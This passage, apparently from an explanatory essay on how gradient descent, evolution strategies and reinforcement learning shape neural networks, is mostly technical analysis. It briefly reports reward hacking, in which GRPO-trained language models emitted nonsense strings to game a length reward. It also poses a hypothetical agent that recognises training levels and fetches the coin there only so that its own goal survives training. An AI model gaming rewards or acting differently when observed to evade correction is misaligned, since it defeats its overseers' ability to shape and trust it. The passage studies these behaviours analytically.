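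That comparison is unfair to the full gradient. In 300 passes through the data SGD makes 117,000 updates, and full-batch training makes 300. Geiping and colleagues therefore changed the procedure in stages:

| Training on the full gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same settings as SGD | 75.42% |
| 3,000 updates and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 87.36% |
| Also capping the length of each update | 93.85% |
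| Also penalising large gradients on small fixed blocks of data, with a higher learning rate | 95.68% |

The last figure matches SGD's to within the variation between runs. These runs still flipped and cropped images at random. The team also tried replacing the random flips and crops with ten fixed versions of each image, which left the starting weights as the only random part of full-batch training. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20%.

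So training can succeed without minibatch noise. The noise may still affect ordinary training, because the penalty in the last stage is designed to imitate its average effect. Simple noise was a poor substitute. Adding random numbers to the gradient in the basic full-batch procedure gave 61.41% accuracy, and multiplying the gradient by random numbers gave 79.25%.

In *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) use a small example to show why the kind of noise might matter. They built artificial loss landscapes from 30 functions that all have a valley in the same place, and most of which have a second valley somewhere else. The training loss was the average of a random sample of these functions. By chance, a sample can contain many functions whose second valleys coincide, which creates a deep false valley that the full collection lacks. SGD's average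 loss on the full collection was 5.33, compared with 11 or more for full-gradient descent, both without added noise and with added noise that did not depend on the data. The sampled functions differ strongly in the false valley, so minibatch noise is large there and tends to push the weights out. SGD still ended badly from some starting points, and the landscapes had only two weights, far fewer than a language model has.

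In realistic training, whether minibatch noise helps seems to depend on whether the data repeat. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared small and large minibatches on image classifiers and a small language model. The small-minibatch runs, which are noisier, eventually did better when training made many passes through the same data. In a single pass, where every minibatch is new, the large-minibatch runs did better at every step count.

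Vyas and colleagues then switched some single-pass runs from small to large minibatches partway through. The loss dropped sharply and from then on followed the curve of a run that had used large minibatches from the start, apart from a shift in time. The noise from small minibatches had apparently slowed these runs without changing their route. The researchers call this shared route the "golden path" and found that the resulting networks also computed similar functions.

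More recent work fits this division. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on the same billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. The loss on held-out text was 2.977 with 64 sequences per minibatch and 3.124 with 512. The large-batch run eventually had the lower loss on its training text, so slow learning cannot explain why it did worse on new text. Min thinks small-batch noise probably limits overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training data. But attempts to add noise of a suitable shape to large-batch training gave no clear and consistent gain, so this explanation remains uncertain.

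*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that only multiply matrices, which makes their training simple enough to analyse mathematically. These networks learn the features of their task one after another, strongest first. The noise along each feature peaks before the network has fully learned it and fades afterwards if the training labels contain no errors. The networks learned features more slowly with SGD than with the full gradient, but in the same order.

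The amount of noise also affects which training algorithm works. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that carefully tuned SGD can compete with Adam on language models about the size of GPT-2 when minibatches are small, although SGD has a reputation for failing at this task.

### Starting weights, data order, dropout and weight decay

People call other things in training random besides minibatch noise. The table sorts the main parts of training by how they relate to one target, the training loss.

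| Part of training | What determines it | Relation to the loss on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on all the data | The slopes of the loss at the current weights | Directed |
| Minibatch noise | The draw of examples, and their gradients | Random, though its size and shape depend on the loss |
| Starting weights (initialisation) | A random number generator, before the first update | Random |
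| Data order | A random shuffle, usually repeated on each pass | Random |
| Dropout | A random number generator switches off some of the network's units for one step | The choice of units is random, and the update to the remaining network is directed |
| Weight decay | A fixed rule shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step | Random, though fully predictable |

Weight decay involves no chance, and *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) notes that it depends on neither the data nor the minibatch. It shrinks useful and useless weights alike, so it is predictable but blind, like Campbell's radar beam. However, if we count a penalty on large weights as part of the training objective, weight decay in plain SGD is exactly the gradient step for that penalty, so it is directed toward the objective.

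A random draw can come from a distribution that people chose for a reason. A random number generator picks a network's starting weights without reference to the data, but engineers chose the weights' typical size because networks that start that way train well. They keep dropout and weight decay for similar reasons. Past selection by people thus builds information about what works into training, even though nothing in the current run influences the draw.

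The order of the data can matter even when the data stay the same. Min compared three ways of repeating the billion tokens. With 512 sequences per minibatch, using the same order on every pass gave a held-out loss of 3.205. Reshuffling the sequences on each pass lowered it to 3.124, and cutting the documents into new sequences each time lowered it to 3.064. With 64 sequences per minibatch, the same changes lowered the loss only from 3.011 to 2.971 in total. Perhaps shuffling partly substitutes for stronger minibatch noise.

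### What the updates are not directed toward

A gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. In the valley example, a learning rate of 0.2 multiplies *x* by 0.8 and *y* by −1 at each step. The gradient at (1, 1) points almost entirely along *y* (its cosine with the *y*-axis is 0.995), but *y* just alternates between 1 and −1. After ten steps the loss has fallen from 5.5 to 5.0, entirely because *x* has shrunk.

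Gur-Ari (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that soon after training starts the gradient lies mostly in a small number of sharply curved directions, and suggested that learning may happen mostly there. In a direct test reported in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), the training loss of a partly trained network stopped falling when updates were restricted to the sharpest directions, but fell as it does under ordinary SGD when those directions were removed from the updates. By a first-order estimate, the sharp directions should account for most of the decrease in loss, but they produced almost no lasting decrease.

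Even an exact gradient does not guarantee that the loss falls at every step. In Geiping and colleagues' full-batch runs, which had no minibatch noise, the loss sometimes rose sharply before recovering. The steps were too long for the curvature, so the researchers capped the length of each update.

An update also involves no foresight. The algorithm doesn't compare routes, and it can't choose a higher loss now to reach a lower one later. With small enough steps and no noise, a run that starts on the side of a shallow valley ends at the bottom of that valley, even if the next one is deeper.

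A lower loss on the training data also does not always mean a lower loss on new data. Training with Min's smallest minibatches, of 16 sequences, eventually gave a lower training loss than training with minibatches of 64, but a higher loss on held-out text. The additional updates lowered the training loss, which is what the algorithm computes them to do.

When training passes through its data only once, by contrast, every minibatch is a fresh sample. Corlouer and colleagues point out that its gradient is then equal, on average, to the gradient over the whole distribution the data comes from. The updates are therefore directed toward performance on new data from that distribution. This applies to much training in practice, since large language models have often gone through their pretraining data at most once, as Cattaneo and Shigida note. The updates aren't necessarily directed toward performance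 on data from other distributions, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle.

The developers' goals affect the calculation only through the data and the loss they supply. Suppose the developers of the taxi model want it to predict the legal fare of €2 per kilometre, but the driver on the short ride overcharged by €1. The right weight is 2, but at that weight the slope of the loss on the two recorded rides is −1, so the next update moves the weight to 2.1. Training eventually settles at 2.2.

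## When does random trial with selection amount to gradient descent?

Some training methods never calculate a gradient. The simplest one changes all of a network's weights slightly at random and measures the loss again. If the loss has fallen, the method keeps the change, and otherwise it restores the old weights. The changes are random with respect to the loss, as mutations are with respect to fitness. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that the method still amounts to gradient descent with added noise when the changes are small enough.

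### Keeping only the improvements

The taxi model, with its single weight, is enough to show why. The weight *w* starts at 1, where raising it lowers the loss. Suppose each mutation adds to *w* a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. Half of the mutations lower *w*. They make the fare estimates worse, so the method rejects them and *w* stays where it is. The other half raise *w*, on average by *s*√(2/π), or about 0.8*s*. If we count each rejected trial as a move of zero, the mean move per trial is half of that:

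*s*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4*s*

With *s* at 0.01, the average trial raises *w* by 0.004, so moving *w* from 1 to 1.6 takes about 150 trials. A single gradient update made the same change in the earlier example.

In a network with many weights, we can split each mutation into a part that points along the steepest slope and a part at right angles to it. When the mutation is tiny, the sideways part doesn't change the loss, so it doesn't affect whether the method keeps the mutation. Among the mutations it keeps, the sideways parts point in opposite directions equally often and cancel on average. The part along the slope behaves like the taxi weight. The mean move is therefore again 0.4*s*, straight downhill, however many weights there are.

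If selection keeps every improvement, however small, and rejects everything else, the steepness of the slope makes no difference, whereas an ordinary gradient update is longer where the slope is steeper. Keeping only improvements therefore corresponds to a variant of gradient descent in which every step has the same length.

Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a more lenient rule, which comes from physics. It keeps every improvement, and it keeps a harmful mutation with probability

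e^(−*β* × increase in loss)

where a larger *β* makes the rule stricter. If the rule kept everything, the mean move would be zero, so any mean move must come from what it rejects. On a slope *g*, a small uphill mutation of size *ε* raises the loss by *gε*, and the rule rejects it with probability of about *βgε*. That removes *βgε*² of uphill movement from the average. Half of all mutations go uphill and *ε*² averages *s*², so the mean move is ½*βs*²*g* downhill. This is proportional to the slope, exactly as in ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of ½*βs*². Physicists had found the same connection in the 1990s between two ways of simulating a particle, one using random trial moves and the other using a force with random kicks.

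A gradient update is more like the average result of mutation and selection together than like a single mutation. The mutations have no preferred direction, so all of the direction comes from selection.

### How much noise remains

Whitelam and colleagues tested their result on small networks. They trained one with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, once with fixed-length gradient steps and 1,000 times with mutations, always from the same starting weights. The individual mutation runs fluctuated around the path of the gradient run, and their average followed it closely, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. Each mutation run used ten million trials to make as much progress as a million gradient steps. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaging 100 mutation runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent. With the lenient rule, individual runs looked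 little like the gradient run, and the match appeared only in the average of 1,000 runs.

Under the strict rule, each trial moves the weights 0.4*s* downhill on average and also shifts them sideways at random. The downhill moves add up in proportion to the number of trials. The sideways shifts partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. If the gradient keeps its direction, the downhill total catches up with the sideways total after about π trials per weight. That is fewer than 300 trials for the 90-weight network, but more than three billion for a network with a billion weights, and each trial requires a fresh measurement of the loss.

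Smaller mutations reduce the noise under the strict rule, because covering the same distance takes more trials and more of the sideways movement cancels. They don't help under the lenient rule, because the mean move shrinks with the square of *s*, so the extra trials add back all the noise that the smaller mutations remove. Under that rule, only a stricter *β* reduces the noise.

The equivalence is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations. Larger mutations can still train a network, but its weights follow a different path from gradient descent, and very large ones fail to train it in any reasonable time. The proof also assumes that the same weights always give the same loss, which isn't true if each comparison uses a new minibatch. It covers a single network that mutates repeatedly, and Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate a network's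 design, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

Unlike plain gradient descent, the lenient rule can eventually escape any local minimum, because it sometimes accepts a higher loss. Over a long enough run, it visits each setting of the weights with a frequency proportional to e^(−*β* × loss).

### Weighting trials by their scores

Rejecting half of the trials wastes information, since a bad trial also shows which direction lowers the loss. An evolution strategy uses every trial. It multiplies each random perturbation of the weights by its score and averages the results.

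In the taxi model, if the score is minus the loss, perturbing *w* = 1 by +0.1 and −0.1 gives scores of −3.425 and −4.625. Multiplying each score by its perturbation gives −0.3425 and +0.4625, which average 0.06. Dividing by 0.1² gives 6, exactly the slope of the score at *w* = 1.

This works in general because, for small perturbations, the score is roughly a constant plus the slope times the perturbation. Multiplying the score by each weight's perturbation makes the constant term average to zero, since the perturbations do. In the slope term, each weight's perturbation multiplies either itself, which averages *s*², or another weight's independent perturbation, which averages zero. The total therefore averages *s*² times the slope. The estimate is right on average, though it can be very noisy with few trials.

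Reinforcement learning often uses a method called policy gradient, which rests on the same idea. Suppose an agent takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*) and receives reward *R*(*a*). The expected reward is the sum of *p*(*a*)*R*(*a*) over all the actions. To improve the agent, we need to know how this sum changes as we adjust the weights that set the probabilities. The slope of log *p* is the slope of *p* divided by *p*, so we can replace the slope of *p*(*a*) with *p*(*a*) times the slope of log *p*(*a*). This turns the sum into an average over the actions that the agent actually takes:

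slope of expected reward = average of [*R*(*a*) × slope of log *p*(*a*)]

The calculation uses only the reward each action produced, so it doesn't require a formula for the reward. If we treat a complete set of perturbed weights as the "action", the slope of log *p* is the perturbation divided by *s*², and the formula becomes the one for an evolution strategy.

An evolution strategy tries different weights, while policy gradient tries different actions with the same weights. Policy gradient needs trials to find out whether an action was good, but it then calculates exactly how each weight affects the probability of that action, so it keeps some of the precision of ordinary gradient training. An evolution strategy also relies on trials to estimate the effect of the weights.

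The resemblance is easy to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular policy-gradient method for language models. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of the rewards. Recent evolution strategies weight perturbed copies of the model in the same way, as Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) explain in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) combines the two methods by taking one answer from each of several perturbed models and then training a separate copy to make the better answers more likely.

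### When behaviours grow like populations

A reinforcement learner can also look like a population of competing behaviours, in which those with high rewards spread. The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes this kind of growth. If behaviour *i* has share *p*ᵢ and reward *r*ᵢ, and *r̄* is the average reward, then

rate of change of *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

A behaviour's share grows in proportion to its current share times its advantage over the average, so a behaviour with a share of zero never appears. This limits what reinforcement learning can add to a model.

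Whether a learning rule follows the replicator equation depends on how it measures a step. Networks usually give each action a number, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives that under plain gradient ascent, each logit changes at the rate *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). In the replicator equation, this is the rate at which the action's share, *p*ᵢ, changes. Converting logits to shares brings in another factor of *p*ᵢ, so rare actions grow more slowly than the equation predicts.

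Suppose a behaviour with reward 1 has a share of 1%, and the only alternative has reward 0. The replicator equation gives a growth rate of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Plain gradient ascent gives about 0.0002, which is fifty times lower. If both behaviours had a share of 50%, plain gradient ascent would be only half as fast. A higher learning rate could therefore match the replicator equation at one of these shares but not at both.

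The replicator equation holds exactly for natural gradient ascent, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. This removes the extra factor, so the change in each logit depends only on its advantage. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) builds a learning rule on this fact. It also shows that the rule matches a common step-by-step version of the equation in the tabular case, where every action in every situation has its own logit. That version multiplies each share by e^(reward) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. *OpenSpiel* (2019) notes that this is the same as an established algorithm called Hedge. In a neural network, the logits depend on shared weights, so strengthening one behaviour also changes others, and the match is no longer exact.

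The replicator rule's sampled updates are also noisier than those of plain policy gradient, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. An action with a probability of 1% turns up in only about one trial in a hundred, so each appearance has to count a hundred times as much for the average to be correct. In plain policy gradient, the extra factor of *p*ᵢ cancels this correction. GRPO also differentiates through the softmax, so the replicator equation is at best a loose description of how language models learn from rewards.

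### Selection among variants and change within them

The replicator equation follows the shares of fixed variants. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, also allows the variants themselves to change. Let *z* be a trait, and let *f* be relative fitness, which is a variant's number of descendants divided by the population's average. The change in the mean trait is then

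Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*, *z*) + E(*f* Δ*z*)

The covariance, Cov(*f*, *z*), measures the extent to which fitter variants have higher trait values, and it gives the change due to selection among variants. The other term, E(*f* Δ*z*), gives the change within variants. Here Δ*z* is the difference in trait value between a variant's descendants and the variant itself, and the term is the average of this difference weighted by fitness.

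If three equally common variants have traits −1, 0 and 1 and fitness 0, 1 and 2, the mean trait is 0. After one generation the first variant has disappeared, the middle one makes up a third of the population and the last one two-thirds, so the mean trait is 2/3. The covariance between fitness and trait is the average of (−1)(−1), 0 × 0 and 1 × 1, which is also 2/3. If descendants are identical to their parents, selection accounts for all the change. If every descendant's trait is 0.1 lower than its parent's, the term for change within variants is −0.1 and the mean rises by only about 0.57.

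Suppose the three variants are copies of a network with one weight, perturbed by −1, 0 and 1, and that their scores are 0, 1 and 2. An evolution strategy multiplies each perturbation by its score and averages the products, which gives (0 × −1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 1)/3, again 2/3. Its update is the selection term of the Price equation multiplied by a learning rate.

Gradient descent on a single network is the opposite case and, by this accounting, involves no selection. There is only one variant, so its share and relative fitness are always 1 and the covariance is zero. When the taxi weight goes from 1 to 1.6, the whole change of 0.6 occurs within that variant.

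Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, does the accounting differently. He starts with a population of parameter settings and rewrites the selection term as the amount of variation multiplied by the slope of fitness. He then lets the population shrink toward a single point. The slope of fitness becomes an ordinary gradient, and in place of the vanishing variation he puts whatever rule the algorithm uses to scale its steps. Gradient descent then falls under selection after all. In his general formula,

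change = metric × force + bias + noise

the force is usually the gradient, and the metric determines how far the parameters move in each direction in response to it. Bias covers changes that don't come from the current gradient, such as momentum or the shrinking of weights. Minibatch noise in SGD falls under noise.

These accounts are compatible because they divide up the same change in different ways. Frank describes the Price equation as a notation that assumes nothing about how values change. Because the equation is true of every process, it can't show whether gradient descent is a kind of selection. That depends on whether we count only the network that exists or also an imagined population of slightly different networks.

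Frank's formula is more informative about what limits each process. In a biological population, the metric is the variation present. If the animals don't vary in some direction, even strong selection can't move the population that way. Strong selection also uses up the variation it acts on. Gradient descent has no such limit, since programmers choose its metric. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES depends on variation, as a population does, but it adjusts its random perturbations to keep enough variation in useful directions.

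### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies long seemed unworkable for large networks because of the number of trials they need. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Tim Salimans and colleagues showed in 2017 that these methods could compete with reinforcement learning on games and control tasks. But Salimans's team and its successors used 10,000 or more perturbed copies of a network per update, and their networks had at most a few million weights.

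Qiu and colleagues trained language models with up to eight billion weights using only 30 copies per update. Each copy always chose the most probable next word, so all the variation came from the weights. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 to make 950. The evolution strategy beat GRPO and another standard method on all seven models tested, and in most cases it reached the same accuracy with less than 20% as many evaluations.

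Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of the evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO, and the large advantage disappeared. Two of their models also appear in the earlier study:

| Model and method | Countdown accuracy, Qiu and colleagues | Countdown accuracy, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
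| Qwen2.5-1.5B, evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO (best setting) | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategy | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO (best setting) | 14.5% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the two studies report similar results for the evolution strategy but very different results for GRPO. This suggests that at least part of the evolution strategy's original advantage came from a weak GRPO baseline, although the studies may also have measured accuracy differently. Abdi and colleagues say the methods are within three or four percentage points of each other, which is true of most of their comparisons but not of the Llama model on Countdown.

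Even so, it is surprising that 30 copies work at all. A random direction among billions is almost at right angles to the gradient, and averaging 30 of them barely helps. Formulas from Hoy and colleagues imply that, for a model with four billion weights, less than a hundred-millionth of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. But using fewer copies adds noise without weakening the average movement toward higher reward, and the noise does little harm if most directions don't affect the task.

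Hoy and colleagues found good evidence that this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, with GRPO and with an evolution strategy, on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. When they trained a fresh model on each task, the evolution strategy reached slightly higher accuracy than GRPO on all four, for example 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown. But when one model learned all the tasks in turn, the evolution strategy moved its weights about 90 to 110 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for the evolution strategy.

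If nearly all directions are flat, meaning that moving along them doesn't affect the reward, the weights should drift like a random walk. The distance travelled should then be about

*α*√(*Td*/*N*)

where *α* is the step size, *T* the number of updates, *d* the number of weights and *N* the number of copies. With a step size of 0.00075, 100 updates, four billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives 87. The distance that Hoy and colleagues measured after the first 100 updates was 87.3. After 400 updates the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0.

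### Forgetting

A random walk through directions that don't matter for one task can still damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO. The evidence comes from one model and one test of older abilities, and they concede that it doesn't capture everything a model might lose.

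The results from Hoy and colleagues are more mixed. Training Qwen3-4B on the four tasks in turn with the evolution strategy lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while training with GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. They also repeated the training once on a Llama model with three billion weights. As that model trained on the other tasks, its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with the evolution strategy and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

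Training Qwen3-4B with 300 updates per task gave the highest accuracy on single tasks, but when the model learned tasks in sequence, its accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply. With 100 updates per task, it fell much less. This fits the random-walk explanation, because the drift continues as long as training does, even after the reward stops rising.

Gradient-based changes can also damage a model's general abilities. Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights by increasing amounts in the direction each method had found. At the same distance, the GRPO direction did more damage than the evolution strategy's direction or a random one. GRPO seems to do less damage in practice because it moves the weights only a short distance.

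### Robustness and reward hacking

An evolution strategy with sizeable perturbations also has a slightly different target from gradient descent. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the target as the expected reward of the perturbed copies, rather than the reward of the unperturbed network itself. For example, if the reward were 10 in a band of weights extending 0.01 standard deviations of the perturbation either side of its centre, and zero elsewhere, a strategy centred on the band would earn an average of only 0.08, because nearly all the copies would miss it. A strategy centred on a plateau with a reward of 5 that extends two standard deviations either way would earn about 4.8. The plateau would therefore score higher on the strategy's target, even though the best single network is in the narrow band.

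In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with a method that estimates the gradient at a single point, using a network with nearly 167,000 weights, as Qiu and colleagues report. The evolution strategy produced networks that were more robust to random changes in their weights. The equivalence with gradient descent does not cover this effect, which disappears as the evolution strategy's perturbations shrink.

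Qiu and colleagues think that the same preference makes reward hacking (specification gaming) less likely. They rewarded a language model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without directly rewarding correctness. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless there was a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy earned similar rewards without this penalty and never produced nonsense.

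Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a setting of the weights that exploits a flaw in the reward may have few neighbours that also exploit it, so the average reward around that setting is low. The second is that GRPO makes a random choice at every word, which gives the model many chances to find an exploit. Both are plausible, but they did not test either directly, and the result comes from one model and one simple reward, with four runs per setting. The later comparisons by Abdi and colleagues and by Hoy and colleagues measured forgetting, not reward hacking. A flaw that many neighbouring networks could exploit would be no harder for an evolution strategy to find.

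### Why equal averages can hide different networks

The equivalence undermines the argument that evolved networks must differ from gradient-trained ones because mutations are blind. With enough small mutations, selection moves the network down the gradient. Someone who expects a difference needs another reason, such as large mutations, a target that averages over many copies, or too few trials for the noise to cancel.

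In practice there are usually too few trials for the noise to average out. If one run drifts one unit left along a flat direction and another drifts one unit right, their average stays at the starting point even though both runs have moved. When general knowledge depends on staying near the starting weights, both runs lose some of it, and you can't see that loss in the average network. Whitelam and colleagues infer that networks trained by either method will generalise in the same way. That follows when the mutations are tiny and the noise almost vanishes, but it doesn't extend to 30 copies of a model with billions of weights.

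The equivalence also covers only the quantity that the method scores. In the coin game, some changes to the weights may affect what the agent does when the coin is in the middle of a level without affecting its reward in training. Gradient descent has no slope to follow for such changes, so it makes them only as side effects of changes that do affect the reward. An evolution strategy makes them at random as well as through side effects. It is unknown whether this random drift changes a model's goals, because the experiments on language models measured only skills and knowledge.

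## Are updates directed toward the model's own goals?

A gradient update lowers the training loss, but it can also make a model better or worse at attaining a goal of its own. Let *U* be a number that measures how far the model's behaviour attains some goal, such as how often an agent reaches the right-hand end of a level. *U* depends on the weights, so it has a slope for each weight, as the loss *L* does. The earlier formula for the change in the loss carries over to *U*, except that each squared slope becomes the slope of *U* times the slope of *L*:

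change in *U* ≈ −*η* × sum of (slope of *U* × slope of *L*)

The sum is the dot product of the two gradients. The update serves the goal if the sum is negative, works against it if the sum is positive, and makes no difference if the sum is zero.

### One update and three goals

Suppose the agent in the coin game has only two weights, *c*, which sets how strongly the coin attracts it, and *r*, which sets how strongly it tends to run right. In the training levels the coin is at the right end, so raising either weight lowers the loss equally. If the loss has a slope of −1 for each weight and the learning rate is 0.1, an update raises both weights by 0.1. The table shows how this update affects three goals, assuming simple slopes for each.

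| Goal | Slopes of *U* for *c* and *r* | Dot product | Change in *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin at the right-hand end | 1 and 1 | −2 | +0.2 |
| Reach a coin in the middle of a level | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay near the start | −1 and −1 | 2 | −0.2 |

When the coin is in the middle, attraction to it helps, but running right carries the agent past it. The two effects cancel in this example, but they don't have to. If the wall at the end of the level were easier to see than the coin, the loss might fall three times as steeply with *r* as with *c*. Under the same reward rule, the update would then add 0.1 to *c* and 0.3 to *r*, and the agent would get worse by 0.2 at reaching coins in the middle.

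We can call the original update directed toward reaching coins at the right-hand end, neutral toward coins in the middle, and directed against staying near the start. This is slightly loose, because the dot product measures what an update does but not why the algorithm made it. Any help or harm with coins in the middle is a side effect, but it can still be consistent, because successive updates will push the agent the same way as long as running right is easier to learn.

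Training can make a model better at achieving goals that the training never rewarded, because different goals require some of the same skills, such as jumping over obstacles. In a network with a billion weights, a goal with no connection to the training objective would have a gradient almost at right angles to the loss gradient, as a random step would be, but few realistic goals are so unconnected.

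### Attaining a goal and keeping it

*U* could instead measure how strongly the weights dispose the model to pursue the goal. An update can improve one of these measures and worsen the other.

Suppose the coin is now always on a ledge in the middle, where an agent running right will miss it. Let *p* be the probability that the agent heads for the right-hand end rather than the coin, and let *s* be the probability that it gets past the obstacles, which is the same for either target. The agent then earns the reward with probability (1 − *p*)*s* and reaches the right-hand end with probability *ps*.

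We can treat *p* and *s* as the weights and start them at 0.9 and 0.2. The slope of the reward is −0.2 for *p* and 0.1 for *s*, so with a learning rate of 0.1, *p* falls to 0.88 and *s* rises to 0.21. The agent is now less inclined to head for the right-hand end, but it gets there slightly more often (18.5% instead of 18%) because it is more skilful. If the updates continue in small steps, this figure rises to about 27%, by which time *p* is down to 0.53. The figure then falls, because the weakening of the goal outweighs the gain in skill. By the time the agent clears every obstacle, *p* is below 0.02.

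A model can also keep a goal that it does not achieve in training. For example, an agent might want to reach the right-hand end of each level, but recognise training levels and fetch the coin in them instead. It would earn nearly all the available reward, so the updates would have little to correct and might leave the goal in place.

So whether training serves a model's goal depends on which measure we use. A model attaining its goal more and more often doesn't show that training is preserving the goal, and high reward doesn't show that training has removed it.

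### The model as the source of variation

A reinforcement learner produces its own training examples by acting, unlike a network that learns from a fixed set supplied from outside. Reward can strengthen only what the agent does, because an action it never takes contributes nothing to a policy-gradient update.

*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that sampling an action to which a policy gives a probability of 10% is equivalent to drawing a random individual from a population in which 10% are of a certain type. This is why the replicator equation, which describes populations, can also describe a single agent.

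Training an agent differs from biological evolution in where new variants come from. An agent's dispositions determine which actions it tries, whereas an organism's mutations do not depend on what it needs. An agent that heads for the right-hand end will try many ways of getting there and few ways of getting anywhere else. Its variation is therefore directed toward its own goal, even though reward determines which variants become more likely.

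A goal can persist in this way without any planning by the agent. If the agent almost never climbs to the ledge, it almost never receives the reward for doing so. Programmers usually have the agent sample its actions with some randomness, so it will reach the ledge eventually, but that can take a very long time.

### How slowly rare behaviour grows

Suppose a behaviour earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0. Under the replicator equation, the behaviour's probability *p* grows at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). At a probability of 0.1 the rate is 0.09, and at one in a million it is 0.000001, or 90,000 times lower. The growth speeds up as *p* rises, however, and the time to reach a probability of one half is only

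ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

With plain policy gradient, the rate is 2*p*²(1 − *p*)². The table shows how long each rule takes to reach *p* = 1/2, in units where the learning rate is 1.

| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 500,000 |

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* gives an example of how this slows learning. An agent plays matching pennies, where it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. With policy gradient, the agent learns to play heads, and by the time the opponent switches, it has become so unlikely to play tails that it is slow to switch too. Hedge, the algorithm that corresponds to the replicator equation, adapts much faster. Adding a third option that always loses widens the gap considerably.

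These figures assume that the agent learns from the average effect of every action. In practice, it has to try the rare action before it can learn from it. A language model that gives eight answers to each question would produce a one-in-a-million answer about once in 125,000 questions.

When several behaviours earn the same reward, their starting probabilities can also determine which one comes to dominate. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that, under plain policy gradient, whichever of two equally rewarded behaviours starts out more common increases its lead. Suppose an agent runs right 20% of the time, goes for the coin 10%, and does something useless 70%, and the first two earn the same reward. By the time the useless behaviour has fallen to 10%, running right has risen to about 75% and going for the coin to 15%, so the ratio between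 them has grown from 2:1 to 5:1. The replicator equation would have kept it at 2:1. The proof simplifies training by treating the behaviours as fixed and changing only their shares.

### Does reinforcement learning only reweight?

If reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does, it might never teach the model anything new. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance against a known solution. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

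1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

so a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 tries with a probability of 92%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but as the number of tries grew, the original (base) models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on 821 held-out competition problems:

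| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

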